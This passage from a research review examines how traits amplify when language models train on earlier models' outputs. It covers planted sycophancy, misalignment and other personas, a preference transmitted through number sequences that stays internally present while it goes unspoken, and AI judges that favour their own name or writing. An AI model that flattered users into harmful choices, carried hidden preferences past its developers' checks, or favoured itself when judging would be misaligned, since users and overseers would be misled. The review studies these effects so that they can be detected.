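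All these losses are worst when each generation's outputs replace the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and added each generation's outputs to it, and found that the models' errors stayed bounded. The compliment example shows why this helps. Suppose every model learns from the original 90 human answers, with a rate of 60%, and from all answers that earlier models have written. The first model's expected rate is still 55%. The second model's is

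$$\frac{1+90(0.60)+90(0.55)}{190}=0.55,$$

and it remains at 55% in every later generation. The prior affects the rate once instead of every time, because it counts for less and less as the collection grows.

Accumulation slows selection but doesn't stop it. If a judge with $w=1.5$ sorts only the new answers in each round, and the models copy the whole collection perfectly, a trait that starts at 2% reaches about 5% after ten rounds. It would reach 54% if the new answers replaced the old ones. The trait's share keeps rising after that because it is higher in each new batch than in the collection.

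A developer can also add fresh human text in every round. If human text makes up a share $H$ of the training data and shows the trait at a low rate, $H$ has the same role in the equation as $L$. A rare trait then stops compounding only when $(1-H)w$ is below 1, so if $w=1.5$, more than a third of the data must be human text.

### Training on the outputs that people prefer

Several researchers have studied selection on its own, in models that train on whichever of their outputs people choose. Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed that this has the same effect as training the model to maximise a reward, even though nobody writes one down. The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives an idea of why the effect compounds. One round multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$,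 up to a constant. If the same judge repeats this $n$ times, and each round starts from the last model,

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,n\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

If one answer scores 0.1 points higher than another and $\beta=1$, one round of training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by only 1.1, but ten rounds multiply them by 2.7 and thirty by 20. As the number of rounds grows without limit, only the highest-scoring answers remain. If the developer instead penalises drift from the original model in every round, the ideal result never goes beyond that of the first round, so the preference doesn't compound.

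Experiments on images show the same pattern. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator trained repeatedly on a curated selection of its own pictures produced more and more airplanes, the category simulated users liked best. The researchers then let an attacker tamper with the selection. Adding real images to the training data moved the generator's output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number did not protect it against the attack.

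Ferbach and colleagues assumed that the judges' preferences stay fixed, but later work has relaxed this assumption. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) covers people whose preferences differ. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, as they might if users come to like what they often see. This changes the levels at which a series of models can settle and adds the risk that preferences and outputs drift together while variety collapses. Real data still helps stabilise the series, and the researchers propose a way to calculate which real data to add and how much. They tested it on small image generators and on GPT-2 trained on news text, which are far simpler than current assistants.

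A judge that favours a trait more as it becomes more common in the model can create a tipping point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w=1.05+p$ and that copying closes a tenth of the gap to a prior that excludes the trait. The threshold is then near 7%, so a trait that starts at 5% fades away, while one that starts at 10% grows to about 78%. A faulty reward that briefly pushed the trait from 5% to 10% would therefore have a lasting effect, because the trait would keep growing after the developer removed the reward.

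## Experiments that train models on their predecessors' outputs

In theory, copying pulls a trait towards whatever the learner already favours, and selection can drive it much further. Roe and colleagues tested both processes on more than 1,000 finetuned models and called repeated finetuning "mostly idempotent", meaning that rounds after the first mostly change nothing. That description fits the many series in which a trait stayed level, but the trait faded in many others and grew in a few.

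### Planted traits under imitation

The researchers planted seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. They planted each one by finetuning a model on a small set of extreme examples. In one bliss example, a user who feels invisible is told that they are "a node in a living myth".

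The seeded model then answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. Roe and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the initial model on these answers, had the new model answer more requests, and repeated the process. Only text passed from one generation to the next. They used Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B with rank-16 adapters for these chat experiments.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so equal probabilities of 60 and 80 would produce a 70. The threshold for amplification was a 15-point rise in the fourth round or later, which a series could not reach if its seeded model scored above 85. The Nvidia score measured general caution, using questions about things like noisy cars and road trips, because Roe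 and colleagues thought pessimism about a single share was too narrow to last.

With SFT, amplification was rare and depended on small details. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3 4B when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data made the results steadier but did not produce growth. The bliss score stayed roughly level when they passed on 250 or 1,000 answers per round. With enough seed examples, the trait lasted at least 20 rounds.

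Chance could explain much of this pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and each successor exactly reproduces the rate in a random sample of 30 of its predecessor's answers. After four rounds, the rate will typically have drifted about 18 percentage points up or down, which is more than the threshold for amplification. With samples of 1,000, the typical drift is about 3 points. This calculation probably overstates the drift, because real traits vary in strength rather than being either present or absent. Even so, a series based on samples of 30 answers is weak evidence of a systematic tendency in either direction.

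Roe and colleagues also ran a version meant to resemble pretraining on web text. The models wrote whole documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next generation trained on those documents. The researchers tested three traits on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials (about 4%): five for bliss, five for Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3 32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50.

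### Repeating the runs that amplified

To check whether the amplification was reproducible, the researchers repeated several of the chat experiments that had shown it, using new random seeds. In half the repeats they reused the original model with the planted trait, and in the other half they planted the trait again from scratch.

| Trait | Amplified with the original seeded model | Amplified with a newly seeded model |
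|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried forward | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column is weaker evidence that amplification is a fluke than it looks, because with a new random seed the model often never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. Roe and colleagues had chosen the smallest number of examples that planted each trait to a given strength, and for hopelessness, about four examples made the difference between almost no effect and a strong one.

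The middle column is the better test, and its results vary by trait. The traits were likely to grow less often in the repeats, because the researchers had picked these cases for having amplified once. The lucky trait never grew again, which is consistent with chance. Hopelessness grew in two-thirds of the repeats, more often than random drift should produce. Amplification may therefore depend heavily on the model that starts a series. This is less reassuring than chance alone would be, because a developer also starts from one particular model and does not get to pick again.

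Amplification was somewhat more robust in the document experiments. When the researchers changed the batch size and learning rate in cases where a preference had amplified, the preference decayed in most of the new runs but amplified again in several.

### Preference training on continuing weights

The results changed when Roe and colleagues replaced imitation with DPO. They seeded Qwen3 4B with 100 pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait. In each later round, they automatically labeled the latest model's response as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, without using a judge, and continued training from the latest model's weights. They meant this to represent users who consistently prefer what a newer model writes.

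These experiments tested four traits. Lucky and bliss rose strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment very little. Growth occurred over a wide range of settings, so it was much less fragile than in the imitation experiments. However, all the evidence comes from one small model.

The mathematics of a single training step helps explain the difference. When a model $\pi_\theta$ trains on its own unfiltered samples, the average push on its weights is

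$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the weight updates from different samples cancel out on average. A model repeatedly trained on its own answers therefore changes only by chance, unless the sampling or filtering distorts those answers.

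In DPO, the first step raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, so the average push is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{j-1}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\pi_{j-1}$ is the latest model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. Training starts from the latest model, so the first term is zero. What remains is a push away from the initial model's responses. If the latest model shows slightly more of the trait than the initial one, the next model moves further in the same direction, and the following round starts from there.

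The lucky trait still grew when the researchers took the rejected responses from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model. A consistent difference between the two sources of responses is enough to make the trait grow, even if the difference is too small to show up in the trait score. The first few models in these series scored close to the initial model, and the trait grew later.

Roe and colleagues then restarted every round from the initial model, using the same kind of pairs, and amplification mostly disappeared. To see why, suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, and each round of training is so short that it can raise the trait's log odds by at most 0.5. If the weights carry forward, the rate can reach 15% after one round, 58% after five and 94% after ten. If every round restarts from the initial model, the rate never exceeds 15%.

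However, this protection depends on the training being short. If each round of DPO ran until the loss could fall no further, the result would be

$$\pi_j(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model the round begins from. In terms of log odds, restarting would multiply the trait's lead over the initial model by $1/\beta$ in every round, and continuing would multiply it by $1+1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, these factors are 10 and 11, so restarting would hardly help. The actual runs used 40 to 160 pairs per round, once each, and stopped far short of this limit. When Roe and colleagues trained restarted models more aggressively, on more pairs and without lowering the learning rate, the trait did increase in one configuration. The increase stopped after the second round, so restarting still prevented compounding.

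Carrying the weights forward was not enough to amplify traits. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 4B on documents it had written, without resetting the weights, and found no significant amplification. The main exception was hopelessness, which grew under SFT in some series whether or not the weights carried forward. Imitation can therefore amplify a trait in particular models, but it lacks the contrast between two sources that lets DPO amplify traits steadily.

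The comparison between SFT and DPO isn't completely fair, because the same 15-point threshold was easier to reach under DPO. SFT often planted a trait strongly at once, which left less room for it to increase beyond the seeded model's level, while the DPO models began close to their ordinary level. The comparison between continuing and restarting within DPO is unaffected because both used the same starting level, and it is the more informative result.

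### Growth at the expense of coherence

When a trait grew under SFT or document training, the model's writing usually deteriorated. The last model in the lucky series answered mostly in strings of luck-related emojis, and the judge gave it close to the maximum score for the trait. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the prompt. Misaligned documents shrank to short, repetitive insults. In some of these cases, the score is probably high more because the model has collapsed into repeating a few symbols of the trait than because the trait is stronger.

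Ordinary measures of language quality can miss this deterioration. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and repetitive text is easy to predict, so it scores well. Roe and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity in short blocks, so that earlier repetitions could not make the text easier to predict, along with sentence length and the share of characters that were emojis.

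DPO avoided much of the damage. The judge's coherence scores generally stayed high as the traits grew, although in a bliss series the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth round. The researchers also estimated the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. A model that always gave equal probability to four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the lucky series, the branching factor initially rose along with the trait, so those models were not just repeating one stock reply. It later fell sharply, along with coherence, in three runs with aggressive settings.

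Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural defence, because developers are unlikely to release a model that answers in emojis. But this defence has gaps even under SFT. Models with amplified sycophancy remained fluent on the surface while praising users who planned to stop taking their medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A user who wanted approval might not notice a problem. The trade-off also applies to large increases in a trait, so a trait that gained a few points per release could stay below the level at which the writing suffers.

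### A preference for owls over ten generations

The traits in the experiments above were visible in the training text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference passed on only through numbers can survive a long series of models. The researchers finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 90 examples that favoured owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained letters. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences and used it to write number sequences for training the next copy, continuing for ten generations.

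The researchers tested every model on 20 prompts that asked it to choose an animal. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate shrank by an average of about 10% per generation. That is close to what the theory of copying predicts for a trait that the learner's prior doesn't favour and that each model copies with a small loss.

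Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. They calculated the average difference between a teacher's activations and the untrained model's, which gave them an owl direction, $\hat v$. To keep the test independent, they built the direction for each series from the teachers of the other two. For a model $M$ and prompt $q$, the score is

$$\hat v\cdot\big[h(M,q)-h(M_{\text{base}},q)\big],$$

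where $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. This score also fell most in the first generation, but then levelled off while the spoken preference kept declining.

When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal score stayed positive for every prompt. Adding the internal shift from one of these models to the untrained model made the untrained model mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who looked only at what the tenth-generation models wrote without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference had disappeared.

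The rate of decay may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three series because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences. Two of the eight teachers they measured wrote mostly words, so the filter removed more than 97% of their output. In a series that began with such a teacher, the preference disappeared. All the models used low-rank adapters, which make this kind of transfer easier.

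### Tendencies the models already had

Roe and Vo planted their traits. Other researchers have followed tendencies that were already in the model, and their results look more like amplification.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the political leaning of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They finetuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles by continuing each headline and each 64-token block of the original text with 64 tokens of its own. They trained the next model on the rewritten articles and continued this process for ten rounds. They measured the rewritten articles' political leaning with a separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same collection.

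Before finetuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. Finetuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then stabilised.

The design favoured this result because Wang and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, which turns a slight leaning into a uniform choice. The text also degraded. By the tenth generation, an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. Labels on such text are poor evidence of a political view. The description also does not make clear whether each generation restarted from the original GPT-2, which matters a great deal in the DPO experiments.

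To separate bias from collapse, the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round. The text remained readable, and only 41.9% of the articles in the tenth generation were right-leaning. Keeping all earlier training data gave a similar 42.7%. In another series, which began with only centrist articles, keeping real articles again kept the text readable, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that bias can grow without collapse. However, the real articles in that series were all centrist, so the model may have been moving towards its original training data instead of exaggerating it.

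They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the bias or the quality of the text. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked the bias, 1,033 tracked the quality, and 389 tracked both. About 364 would track both by chance if the two groups were unrelated, so the figures are consistent with the claim that bias and collapse involve different parts of the network. The figures don't show that either group of neurons causes the changes in bias or quality.

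Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compare restarting with continuing more directly in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights on 27,752 short biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions, and then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. In one version the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

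The inequality score combines, across professions, the differences between genders in how often the model recognised the right profession. A higher score means greater inequality. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The MMLU score before the first round was 42.1.

| How the model wrote biographies | Starting weights in each round | Gender gap before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | MMLU after 5 rounds |
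|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed real openings | Restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Completed real openings | Carried forward | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Wrote new ones from examples | Restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Wrote new ones from examples | Carried forward | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the bias grows under both methods, and more so when the weights carry forward. The table supports only part of this. The gap widened in the first round in all four versions, before the exam score had fallen much. But in the first row it barely changed after that, so the bias was amplified but did not compound. In the last row the gap returned almost to its starting level, perhaps because the model was breaking down, since its exam score of 24.6 is about what guessing would produce on questions with four options. The researchers also report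 a single figure for each round without a margin of error, and the gap sometimes moved by several points in either direction between rounds.

The clearest case of steady growth with restarts comes from Guo and colleagues, who measured sentence structure and how often a model used regular verb forms. In English, the rate of regular forms rose from 0.62 in the original text to 0.69 after three generations and 0.87 after ten. It also rose in German and Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" was still used almost everywhere in the tenth. Selecting passages by quality slowed the change, and the English rate reached 0.71 instead of 0.87.

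The preference for regular forms compounded across generations, and neither a judge nor weights carried over from the previous generation caused this. A likely explanation is that regular forms are easier for the base model to learn and every generation starts with the same leaning. Guo and colleagues also sampled at a temperature below 1, which favours common forms. They repeated each condition with five random seeds, so the trend is much better established than the changes in the biography experiment. It concerns grammar, though, and preferences between tasks or values may behave differently.

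### Why the results differ

| Study | Tendency | Where it came from | Restarted each round? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Seven personas and beliefs | Planted | Mostly | Level or fading, with rare growth |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Four of the same traits | Planted | No | Growth, strongest for lucky and bliss |
| Vo and colleagues | Liking for owls | Planted | Yes | Slow decay |
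| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | Right-leaning news | Present in GPT-2 | Unclear | Growth, then level |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Gender bias about professions | Present before the first round | Both versions | Early growth, then mixed |
| Guo and colleagues | Regular verb forms | Present in the base model | Yes | Steady growth |

Where the tendency came from explains much of the disagreement. Each restart brings back the starting model's leanings, which work against a planted trait but reinforce a tendency the model already had. Iterated learning theory, including the version by Ren and colleagues, predicts this. Experiments with planted traits are therefore a poor guide to unintended preferences that come from pretraining, such as the inherited leaning of some reward models towards words like "freedom". Restarting from the same base model would remove a habit picked up in later training,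 but it would restore a pretrained one.

The way outputs are sampled also affects the result. Wang and colleagues always took the most likely token and Guo and colleagues favoured likely ones, so both exaggerated whatever was already common. In a statistical simulation by Wang and colleagues, the distribution kept narrowing around one value when each generation gave extra weight to examples that were likely under its predecessor, but stayed the same when the data was copied without that weight.

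No one has yet varied the origin of a trait while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by taking a preference that a base model already has, planting an equally strong preference that it lacks, and running both through the same series of models with the same sampling.

### From small experiments to real releases

Roe and colleagues infer that amplification through imitation is unlikely to arise by accident in real training. Their best evidence is that growth disappeared as they added data, and real developers use far more data. Developers also mix in human text and remove repetitive answers, which should weaken a planted trait further. The inference seems reasonable for a trait that a developer accidentally introduced late in training and that nothing continues to reward.

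The evidence against amplification is weaker for milder traits. The seed examples were extreme, and an extreme trait has more room to fall than to rise. A slight preference starts much lower, so a small, steady push could raise it for many generations. The experiments could not have detected such a push. A trait that gained one point per round would be only 10 points higher after ten rounds, too little to count as amplification, and in series with 30 answers per round the gain would be lost in the noise. A trait that held its level for 20 rounds with larger samples is better evidence against a steady push, but that result covers only bliss in one small model.

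Real training, such as Olmo 3's, also combines stages that these experiments kept separate. The experiments with planted traits suggest that the SFT stage would pass on a trait at about the same strength or lower, and that the preference stage could strengthen it if the chosen responses show more of it. Whether the trait grows over several releases depends on how long each stage lasts and whether the developer restarts, and none of these studies measured the stages' combined effect. As a first test, Roe and colleagues propose alternating rounds of DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated set of examples to see whether those examples keep the trait from building up.

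## Selection by AI judges, users and developers

In their DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues automatically marked the newest model's response as the better one, so they needed no judge. In ordinary development, another model often scores the answers, users show which answers they like, and the developer decides what to keep from one release to the next. Each of these selectors can strengthen an existing trait by slightly favoring answers that show it.

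### How a model's verdicts become training data

In training on AI feedback, a language model replaces human raters. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called self-rewarding, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and then picks the best one or ranks them in pairs. The developer trains the model further on the winners. The judge can also be a different model, as when Qwen3 32B scored Olmo 3's chat answers. With self-rewarding, a trait can spread through both writing and judging, because a model that prefers long answers will write them and also choose them.

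An AI judge may favour anything connected with its own name, prose in its own style, or answers that express its values. Training answers usually carry no label that identifies the writer, so a preference for its own name can usually affect only answers that discuss AI models or companies. A preference for its own style can affect any answer, and a preference for its values can affect any answer that takes a side.

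### A preference that follows the name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments, the latest in January 2026, on eight models. In the main test, a model sees eight pleasant words such as "joy" and eight unpleasant ones such as "agony", and must write either its own name or a rival model's after each. A word counts in the model's favour if it is pleasant and paired with the model's own name, or unpleasant and paired with the rival's. On OpenAI's website, GPT-4o assigned 98% of the words in its own favour when the rival was Gemini. Through the programming interface, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from chance.

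The researchers suspected that GPT-4o had no information about its identity when they used it through the programming interface. The website apparently adds a system prompt that first identifies the model as ChatGPT, but the programming interface doesn't. They therefore added a similar line, giving the model either its true name or its rival's.

| Model | Rival | Words in the model's favour, given its true name | Words in the model's favour, given the rival's name |
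|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Kingo (invented) | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo (invented) | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% |

A figure near zero means that the model gave nearly all the pleasant words to the rival whose name it had been given. Kingo doesn't exist, so no training text can have praised it. The preference largely follows the name in the prompt and is only weakly tied to a particular developer or set of weights. However, newer models may not need a name in the prompt. When Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models about their identity, the models named the right family in 314 of 320 answers.

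The percentages probably exaggerate the strength of the preference. Without a name, GPT-4o's answers averaged close to 50%, but their standard deviation was 0.475, close to the maximum of 0.5. The model usually gave nearly all the pleasant words to one side, so the added line could change the percentages a lot just by influencing which side that was.

Practical decisions give a better idea of the preference's size. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots on seven-point scales. When the prompt told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When the prompt told it that it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The researchers estimated that the option linked to the assigned name would win 65.6% of comparisons across all these tests. A judge that favored a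 rare trait at this rate when choosing training answers would multiply the trait's odds by about 1.3 in each round. Such a judge would favor the trait more strongly than Juzek and Ward's raters favored AI-typical words, but the effect would apply only to a narrow trait, such as praise for the judge's own model family.

When Lehr and colleagues told the models to be "neutral and unbiased" on six of the tests, the rate fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%. In the word task, the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's figure from 94.3% to 83.5% and left Gemini's at about 99%. The researchers take this as evidence against role-playing, because a model that was playing a role should also have played a neutral assistant when told to. This isn't conclusive, since the task still required a name after every word. Their better evidence is that both models paired words like "me" with pleasant words when no system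 prompt gave them an identity. Prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT" had mixed effects. In two of six tests, a model favoured its own name more when told it was not that model than when told it was not the rival, so mentioning a name may also make a model favour it. For developers, removing model names from the judge's prompt and from the answers is a more promising safeguard than asking the judge to be fair.

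### Whether models overrate their own writing

A judge can recognise or simply like a style without seeing a name. Xu and colleagues measured how far six models overrated their own work, mostly translations into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. They defined the bias as

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat q_i-q_i),$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the score a model gives its own translation and $q_i$ is the translation's true quality. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error costs 1 point and each major error 5, down to −25. A model that scores its own good translations highly has no bias by this definition, so the measure already allows for the possibility that its text is better. The weak point is the true quality, which the researchers mostly estimated with a program that compares a translation with a correct one.

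In self-refinement, a model translates a sentence, lists its own errors and rewrites the translation, accepting the new version only if its own score rises. A graduate student who checked 50 Yoruba examples after ten rounds found no measurable improvement, but GPT-4's bias on these examples had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-4 gave a perfect score to one translation about healthy rats that had developed diabetes, although the original described mice that had recovered from it. The translations did become more fluent, but not measurably more accurate.

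No model's weights changed, so this growth is not amplification across generations. Xu and colleagues also imitated the selection stage of self-rewarding by having three open models choose the best of up to 32 of their own translations, again without training on the chosen ones. For Llama 2 7B, the bias rose from 8.8 points with a single translation to 20.9 with 32.

Any noisy judge would produce some of this increase. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge will overrate its top-scoring candidate by about 5 points on average if there are four candidates, and by about 10 if there are 32. Unlike these random errors, a consistent preference for a familiar phrase carries over to the next model.

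Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating style with 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored these too low. Each model then paraphrased the translations, which made them worse, but the models treated the new versions as improvements. Feedback from an outside scorer reduced the bias and led to better translations, though this scorer could see the correct translation, which most judges can't. The bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after the fifth round of refinement, while that of the smaller ones kept growing.

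A judge may also like model-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which a journal published the following year, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between human and model-written texts about products and research papers. The models mostly favoured text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers warn that AI agents could come to discriminate against people in this way. To find out whether a judge has an additional liking for its own text, one has to compare several writers and several judges. Let $P_{jk}$ be the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ prefers text by model $k$ to human text. For two models A and B, the own-model premium is

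$$\tfrac12\big[(P_{AA}-P_{AB})+(P_{BB}-P_{BA})\big].$$

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares writers and judges in the results of Laurito and colleagues and reports no detectable own-model premium, meaning no extra preference by judges for their own model's text. For example, suppose judge A picks A's text over human text 80% of the time and B's text 70% of the time, while judge B picks them 78% and 68% of the time. Both judges pick A's text 10 points more often than B's, so the premium is zero. If the finding is right, a developer who uses another company's model as a judge won't escape the bias towards model-written text, and models from different companies may grow more alike.

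Lehr and colleagues cite research in which AI judges still preferred their own text after allowing for its quality. Some defenders of AI judges say the judges prefer this text because it is better, and Lehr and colleagues accept that quality explains part of the effect. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which models rated their own texts higher even when people judged the quality to be equal. Familiarity might explain this, or a preference for a certain style might shape both a model's writing and its ratings, much as a person might imitate an admired author.

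The reply matters more for fairness than for amplification, because even a judge that always picks the better answer for the right reasons passes on any other habits those answers share.

### Users who learn from the models they rate

Users select by rating answers, complaining, and switching to another product. The models they use may already have shaped their tastes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which people adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI system almost exactly, and pushed back only when the bias was extreme. They argue that such decisions flow back into training text and feedback, so that biases "compound across generations", but they did not test this.

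Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe the whole loop mathematically. In their model, one AI and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone takes measurements, which have random errors. The AI also learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from the AI's. If $q$ stands for confidence and $p$ for the part of it that comes from one's own measurements, then at each step

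$$q_{\text{AI}}'=p+\lambda_1\sum_i q_i,\qquad q_i'=p+\lambda_2\,q_{\text{AI}}.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other side's confidence at a tenth of its stated value. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each user's rises by $\lambda_2$, and the AI then gets $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ back from each of them. The original unit has returned as

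$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by their trust in the AI and by the AI's trust in each of them. If this product is below 1, the echo of the users' own beliefs dies away and the group settles on the truth. Above 1, the echo grows each time beliefs pass from the users to the AI and back, until it outweighs new measurements and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 1. Raising the trust to 0.11 makes it 1.21, and ten rounds then multiply the echo by almost seven. The cause is double counting, because users treat the AI as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it. Qiu and colleagues note that having many users doesn't guarantee false certainty, since trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. Fact-checking and abilities the AI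 acquires without human input also work against it.

The same feedback loop could strengthen tastes, even though there is no correct taste for the group to get wrong. A model that slightly favors a cheerful tone might accustom its users to cheerfulness. If they then rate cheerful answers more highly, their ratings look to the developer like independent evidence of what people want.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including falling populations and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The same model also played an authority that read everyone's opinion and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four subjects converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held in eight runs.

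Opinions about Ginsburg started close to 0.5 on average and ended around 0.9. An authority that only averaged opinions would have kept the group near the middle, so the model probably added its own leaning. The simulation is therefore relevant to unintended preferences, but it is weak evidence about people. One model played every part, the prompts specified how far the characters should trust the authority, and nobody retrained a model.

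The researchers also looked for the loop in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They arranged the concepts in the conversations into a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. Two randomly chosen concepts count as diverse if the smallest branch containing both is very broad. The researchers mainly studied concepts about morality, politics and religion, and asked whether users' messages became less diverse when the site switched to a new version of a model.

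Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5, but the slope of the trend decreased at all three version changes with enough data. Qiu and colleagues argue that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope suggests that the new version caused it. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

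The declines may have other explanations. A new version may attract different tasks, or users may move some of their work from one model to the other. The new version may also change how people write without having learned anything from them. Qiu and colleagues don't know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations, and they say they cannot yet explain the declines. The data are at most evidence that a new version affects what users write, not that users' altered views then affected the next version. A narrower range of subjects also isn't the same as a change in preferences.

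### Developers who keep what they have

Developers also favour existing traits when they make no changes. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that behaviour intended for today's models may carry over to much more capable ones by default. Developers describe the behaviour they want in documents called model specs, which they present as temporary. OpenAI says its spec looks up to three months ahead. Forethought expects four kinds of inertia to make the behaviour last longer than that.

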